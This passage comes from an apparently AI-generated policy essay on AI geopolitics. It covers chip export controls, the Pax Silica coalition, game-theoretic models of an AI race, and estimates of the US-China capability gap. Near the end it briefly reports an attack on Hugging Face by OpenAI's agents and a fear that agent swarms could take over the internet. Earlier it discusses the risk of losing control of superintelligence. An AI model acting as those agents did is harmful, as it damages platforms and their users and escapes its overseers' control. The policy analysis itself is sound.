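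C usually has jurisdiction over the break-in because the victim is there, and many states apply their computer-crime laws to damage on their own territory, whoever caused it. But the logs are in B and the developer's staff are in A, so C's prosecutors must ask both governments for help, which often takes months. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a treaty on cybercrime, helps its members get data preserved in the meantime. Even with the logs, a prosecution may fail, because intrusion offences generally require intent and no person intended the break-in. A negligence claim seems more promising, provided the developer has assets in C or courts in A will enforce the judgment.

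A law in A that required prompt notice to foreign victims would help C, but California's law does not require such notice. Reports under that law go to a state office, which has no duty to warn a hospital abroad.

Most of these powers disappear if the developer publishes the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a 200-gigabyte file, and anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download that in about 27 minutes. From then on A can punish the developer but cannot recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards with further training. If B shuts down one host, the user can move to a country D. C may be left looking for an anonymous user. The one national decision that still protects everybody is A's decision, before publication, whether to allow it. (Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so A's security rules matter to C as well.)

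### Controlling chips together

Allies can cover some of these gaps by acting together, and so far they have done the most on hardware. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can control them more easily than model weights. In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence for any chip above a set performance level, including many chips made abroad with American technology. The controls also depend on allies, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023.

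Washington has applied the policy unevenly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more capable H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Tencent's 150,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 19 days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

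The export rules also did not stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals in November 2026. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on its trade blacklist with six other firms from the region.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce its partners' dependence on suppliers that could pressure them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration. India joined in February 2026, and the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and several Latin American countries were among those that joined at the June summit, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

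That summit also produced the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which more than 20 countries support. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, presented the declaration as an alternative to governing AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He offered partners "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough without owning every part of the supply chain. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau also dismissed AI governance through the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has promoted.

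On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's announcement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early press reports counted nine, and NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* omits Singapore. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power grids and networks that the industry needs. They plan five working groups and a joint list of technologies to protect. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

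A joint export control list would matter because the member with the weakest controls limits how well the whole coalition's controls work. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept such a list against the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, and each member enforced it at home. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company nevertheless sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers.

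Pax Silica covers the inputs to AI but sets no rules on what members' own developers may do with them. Australia had been a member for six months when the Medicare breach happened, and membership did not get it an earlier warning. One of the five working groups is due to cover AI security and resilience, so it could take up incident reporting.

### Negotiating from a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the most ambitious version of the coalition strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A group of democracies would secure the supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The group would then share the benefits with countries that supported it, until the remaining rivals were better off accepting the same deal than competing.

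A lead in AI could give a coalition time for caution, since a coalition nine months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first. It could also give the rival a reason to negotiate, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from a deal. Neither benefit is guaranteed, and the first requires the leader to spend the time on safety, which competition between companies inside the coalition may prevent.

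The main objection is that the strategy gives the excluded rival a reason to race. Beijing cannot know what a coalition with decisive superiority would demand, or whether it would keep its promises once nobody could enforce them. Being behind becomes more dangerous as the lead looks more valuable. Chinese officials already describe the coalition as hostile. A foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the declaration's signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

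In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Defenders of the controls can cite this as good evidence that the controls did not create China's ambition. But the controls still seem likely to have made Chinese leaders more determined to build their own chips. They also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The controls probably limit China's compute now and speed up its search for substitutes.

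Exclusion has not ended talks. The San Francisco Declaration came four days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, with AI safety on the agenda.

If China is replacing what it cannot buy, the controls provide the most leverage now and will provide less as Chinese factories catch up. A coalition that wants to trade them for limits on frontier AI should therefore make its offer early. Congress may soon make such a trade harder, because one provision lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. No president could then offer to lift the ban without Congress's approval.

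## The race argument and the games that model it

The coalition strategy uses a lead in AI as bargaining power. Others conclude from the same competition that a state must not slow down at all, because a rival that kept going would gain a decisive advantage. This *race argument* counts against a strict domestic licensing law as much as against a treaty, so it also challenges some versions of the national approach.

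### The premises

1. Whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. A rival is close behind and wants that advantage.
3. If one state holds back, the rival will carry on.
4. Losing to the rival would be worse than the extra risk that comes from racing.

If all four are true, each state should develop AI as fast as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument similarly before arguing against it. In their version, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

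AGI could do the work of scientists and engineers, so the state that controlled it might pull ahead first in its economy and then in its weapons. Some advocates of racing also expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved systems speed it up further. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

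The belief that a rival is close can start a race even if the belief is false. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023).

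Premise 3 is plausible if it means that a rival would ignore one state's unilateral pause. But advocates of the race argument often need the much stronger claim that no arrangement could make both sides hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that "there is no pause button" and that compliance with any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. Supporters of a treaty can accept the weaker claim, because they propose that each state hold back only if the other does.

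As for premise 4, many advocates of racing accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but argue that speed adds little to the danger. They say that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so a slowdown would delay safety research too, and that advanced systems might do some of that research.

### The security dilemma

A state can end up in a race without wanting conquest. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, the *security dilemma*, in 1978. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) summarise it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND: countries that try to make themselves safer often threaten others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities.

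AI fits this description well. A model that finds flaws in software lets a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A rival that learns of the model cannot see which use the government intends, so it builds a similar model. The first government then takes the rival's project as proof that it was right to worry.

### A race between two states

A simple example with invented numbers shows when this ends in a race. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Sole leadership is worth 10 to the leader, a shared outcome is worth 5 to each state, and falling behind is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each.

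Suppose that any racing, by one state or by both, brings a catastrophe with probability p. If both race and avoid catastrophe, they share the outcome. A state that races alone can then expect

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

If it also held back, it would get 5. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore better than holding back only when 10 − 30p is more than 5, which means p is below 1/6, or about 17 percent.

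If the rival is already racing, however, joining in is worth 5 − 25p and holding back is worth −20p, so joining in is better unless catastrophe is certain. In this version, the rival has already created the danger, and holding back does not reduce it.

At a risk of 10 percent, the payoffs are as follows, with state A's first:

| p = 0.1 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
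| **A races** | 7, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by racing, whether B holds back (7 instead of 5) or races (2.5 instead of −2), and the same is true of B. So both race and each gets 2.5, although each would have got 5 if both had held back.

At a risk of 30 percent, the temptation to race alone disappears:

| p = 0.3 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −6, 1 |
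| **A races** | 1, −6 | −2.5, −2.5 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, or *Nash equilibria*, in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Either both hold back, or both race even though each would be better off if they stopped together.

Now suppose that a second racer makes things much worse, perhaps because each state drops its safety tests to keep up with the other. One racer creates a risk of 0.1 and two create a risk of 0.4:

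| Risk 0.1 or 0.4 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −2 | −5, −5 |

This is *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state wants to race if the other will hold back, but would rather fall behind than have both race. Each therefore gains from convincing the other that it will never stop, for instance by announcing a huge programme that would be embarrassing to cancel. The danger is that both states do this and end up racing each other.

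Which game the two states are in depends on what they believe about the risk:

| Belief about the risk | Race if the rival holds back? | Race if the rival races? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, and a second racer adds little | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| High with one racer, and a second adds little | No | Yes | Assurance game |
| Low with one racer, much higher with two | Yes | No | Chicken |
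| High with one racer, much higher with two | No | No | Neither state races |

In the last row, the states don't need a treaty. With a risk of 0.3 if one state races and 0.5 if both do, joining a race is worth −7.5 and staying out is worth −6, so each state holds back whatever the other does.

The 1/6 threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. A government that thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction might put the loss at 100 instead of 20, which lowers the threshold to 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to fall behind, because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of falling behind.

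The fear of falling behind does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, a state should hold back if it is at least 47 percent confident that its rival will too. If being dominated by the rival were as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be 81 percent confident. So a state that dreads its rival's victory and also thinks racing is very dangerous is in an assurance game where mutual restraint is hard to achieve, not a prisoner's dilemma.

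### What the formal models add

In real races, states choose how much safety to give up, and they often don't know how far ahead their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled both features in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

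When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

with safety capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger μ, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, means more. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

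| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and teams that learn they are evenly matched keep lowering their safety standards below each other's.

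In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

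Luck also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete more. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Openness therefore seems most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will pay off. However, the model doesn't include agreements, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of openness, which is that each state can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing.

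The same article gives suggestive historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. But the article has only one case for each combination of openness and distance between rivals, and the missile case shows a state building faster, which is not quite the same as cutting corners on safety.

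Models that let states choose whether to race give results closer to the two-state example. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Both accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The situation is therefore a "dilemma", as the study's title calls it, only under some of the beliefs that governments might hold.

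In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also allow for one state being ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and research is fairly predictable, then under their formulas a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

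A lead changes this. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both pause. The leader then pauses, but the laggard races because it would very likely lose if both paused. If the winner's advantage is only half as large, the laggard pauses too. A coalition that wants to negotiate from a lead therefore has good reason to make its rival an early, credible promise to share the benefits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, similarly finds that a laggard waits when it is weak or when hostility is moderate, but may gamble when it is capable and very hostile.

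Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the early summits, which are a weak guide to what governments believe, especially since later summit declarations were milder. Two of the preprint's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the preprint's algebra.

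### Whether racing defeats itself

The models take the risk of racing as given. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race argument's own premises imply a high risk. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They then describe three dangers.

The first is war, because a state that expects to be at the leader's mercy once the leader builds superintelligence has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before then. A programme of this size is hard to hide, so the trailing state will probably know how far it has got. The trailing state might not attack if it hasn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there is little reason to race against it. It might also hold back if it expects to win, but then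 the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. If the trailing state can steal the model's weights, the leader loses its lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

This is the least certain part of their case. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb. Research on arms races and war is also mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study which found that most arms races make conflict more likely but nuclear build-ups do not. But nuclear weapons left each side able to retaliate, whereas the race argument assumes that superintelligence would remove that ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could help turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into a war.

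The second danger Katzke and Futerman describe is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat the world's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. They add that a decisive lead probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves developers the least time to test whether the system does what they want.

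Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strengthen this point by answering the claim that safety research needs fast progress. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer is willing to stop when the tests show that it is. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long.

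The third danger is tyranny at home. Whoever controls an AI that can overpower foreign states may also be able to overpower courts, legislatures and voters. If a democracy wins a secret race to build such an AI, the AI could therefore be used to end the way of life it was built to protect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the prize is as large as advocates believe. A small lead may not be enough for domination, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They need this point because the dangers of racing do not by themselves remove the prisoner's dilemma. When they add those dangers to their table of payoffs, the value of mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, but a state that holds back alone still gets 0 and a lone racer still gets 4, against 3 each for mutual restraint. Each state is still tempted to race alone unless the payoff for doing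 so also falls.

Together, the two papers make racing hard to defend. If the advantage is decisive, pursuing it is very dangerous, and if it isn't, losing the race is less of a disaster. Advocates' best reply is probably that the advantage would be large but not decisive. A state that fell years behind in AI might lose one cyber conflict after another without being conquered, and preventing its rival's lead might not be worth a war. Katzke and Futerman do not object to this sort of general competition, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. But a government that sees a rival building a new data centre may not be able to tell which of the two the rival is engaged in.

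### The assurance that is missing

A state may have reason to race now even if mutual restraint would be better for everyone than mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers every outcome of that as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. If some arrangement cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would do better to stop.

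So the decision depends on how sure each state can be that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it need not be very sure, because the more dangerous racing is, the less trust restraint requires. The two-state example supports them, since a state must be 80 percent confident in its rival's restraint when racing carries a 20 percent risk, but only 20 percent confident when the risk is 50 percent.

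They also suggest that two rational states which recognise each other as rational would need little enforcement, which seems too optimistic because rational governments can disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts the risk at 30 percent and B puts it at 10 percent. B wants to race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too, since its payoff is −2.5 if it races and −6 if it doesn't. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. Two cautious governments could even race each other if each wrongly thought the other was confident. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model, in which incentives favour acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate on a shared understanding of the risks.

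Agreement is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the states face the same choice again and again. With the payoffs for a 10 percent risk, a state that breaks an agreement gets 7 once and then 2.5 in every later round, instead of 5 each time. Keeping the agreement is better as long as the state values each round at least 44 percent as much as the one before. This works for ordinary competition over many years. It fails if one breakout can win the whole contest, because no later round is left in which to punish the cheat. The claim that the prize is decisive therefore matters most to the race argument when the game is repeated.

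Advocates of racing can therefore accept nearly all of the case against it and still reply that nobody can yet give the assurance that mutual restraint needs. This is a strong argument against a state pausing alone in the hope that its rival follows, but a weaker one against trying to build that assurance, which a state can do while it continues development. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement could work, so showing governments a better outcome may not be enough for them to reach it. Each side could learn from inspections what the other is building, but would learn much less about how dangerous the other believes it to be.

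## How well the race argument fits the United States and China

In a formal model, the modeller chooses the size of a lead and the value of winning, but governments have to estimate them. The American version of the race argument depends on estimates that China is close behind, that it is pursuing the same decisive prize, and that it would take the lead if the United States slowed down.

### How far behind China is

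Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one capability score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on that score, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures give different answers even for a single model. DeepSeek's own technical report puts its V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only a few months old when V4 Pro came out. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which is eight months older. The UK's AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to NDTV.

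Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of subjects. CAISI found that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, so the overall lag depends on how the subjects are weighted. Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI has a stake too, as part of a government that wants to be ahead. It reported a widening gap, while the British institute found that the gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since shrunk.

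The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest when measured by scores instead of dates. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But when two models are near the top of a test, their scores can't differ by much. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of 100 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more. On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American model scored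 65.

Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that one can compare a trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones in 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points. Frontier scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes more than six months.

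| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Top models, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top models on LiveBench, September 2026 | 3 percent |
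| Artificial Analysis | Top public models, November 2026 | 18 points (65 against 47) |

All these figures are for models that someone outside the company can test. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead.

The gap between American and Chinese models may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could reach nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and American companies have made *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one) harder.

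China is close behind the United States, but there is little sign that it is about to overtake. It is close partly because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, the institute concluded that this compute advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months.

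### Whether China wants the same thing

Chinese policy documents mostly discuss using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications. According to a JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on deployment.

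Some observers call the Chinese strategy "fast follow". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts somewhat weaker models until then and tries to win on applications. Spending fits this account. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

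Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, though. Chan also said Chinese developers are short of chips and capital, so they might spend far more if they could. In the same speech on applications, Xi called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 his company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

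Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story, and that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on his later work with several co-authors, describes how companies used that story. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Defence companies also used the warning about China to argue for a larger military role for AI.

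This history is a reason to doubt what the companies say, but a claim can be both profitable and true, and the article accepts that some of the people making it are sincere. Anthropic took the opposite view in May 2026, arguing that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that he feared authoritarian governments would use stronger models to gain "permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. That fear is about what Beijing would do with superior AI, so it doesn't depend on China having a crash programme today.

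The public evidence seems to support a position between the two readings. China wants to be a leading AI power, and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but nobody has shown that the state has organised a race to get there first. The difference may matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests, because if American companies build superintelligence, a country that successfully copies them might have it some months later, even if it never set out to race.

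### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's programme before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead between continents. American agencies knew that the rocket worked but not how many the Soviet Union was building, so they estimated how many it could build. In August 1958 they jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

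Khrushchev's boasts about his missile factories made these numbers believable. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election. American spy planes had found few launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country. Corona satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, covered far more. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Soviet Union had only four.

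Much of the mistake came from treating what the Soviet Union could build as what it had decided to build. It would be easy to make a similar mistake about China by assuming that its government has decided to pool its companies' chips for one enormous training run because it could in principle do so. The correction also came too late to stop the American build-up. The United States had deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union then built enough to overtake it.

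The comparison doesn't show that fear of China's progress is mistaken. In the missile case Americans wrongly thought they were behind, whereas today nearly every estimate puts them ahead. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't show what model is training inside a data centre.

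### Whether there is a finish line

Trump told the UN in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence (by which he meant AI in general) is "the group that wins", as MeriTalk reported. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A lead of a few months matters that much only if something decisive happens before China catches up.

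In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a state powerful.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to doubt the race argument. He argues that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy, even when another country led in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly by training many mechanical engineers and using machine tools in one industry after another. If AI works like this, the contest will last decades,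 and a seven-month lead in models won't decide it.

Price could then matter more than being first. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argues that the real Chinese threat is "good enough" AI that becomes the world's default choice. CAISI's results give this some support, since V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. In a contest over adoption, slower progress at the frontier would do the United States little harm, although strict rules on using AI could harm it a great deal.

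The strongest argument that the AI race has a finish line is that an intelligence explosion could make a small lead grow instead of fade. Ding's historical cases involve technologies, such as electricity, that did not improve themselves, so they are a poor guide if AI does. Amodei says this self-improvement has begun across the industry. But Katzke and Futerman point out that sudden gains also leave developers the least time for testing.

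American policy doesn't treat the race as winner-takes-all. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to China, which a government would hardly do if it were convinced that the next few years would decide the race for good. Defenders can say the sales keep China dependent on American hardware, but that is a strategy for a long competition.

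### Whether slowing would forfeit the lead

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for both a slower pace and a protected lead. He says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe.

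The plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to allow regardless of what its competitors do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on military uses of biology and AI's ability to improve itself, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

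Amodei also wants Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he keeps both halves of the plan and proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

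According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump rejected the slowdown but shares the aim of staying ahead. He told the UN that America leads China "by a lot", which is in tension with his refusal to slow down, since a large lead leaves more room for caution. Amodei's trade measures also carry risks. Beijing could respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Chan says in the same article that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

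China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese commentators replied in more detail in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said that Amodei contradicts himself by trying to hold China back while admitting that he needs its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation when people see its technology as deciding the fate of nations.

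The commercial charge has some merit, and some American investors make it too. But a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic, and its motives don't tell us whether the United States could safely slow down. Xiang's complaint is more serious. A state can limit a rival's access to chips and still bargain with it, but Beijing has little reason to help manage a pace designed to keep China behind.

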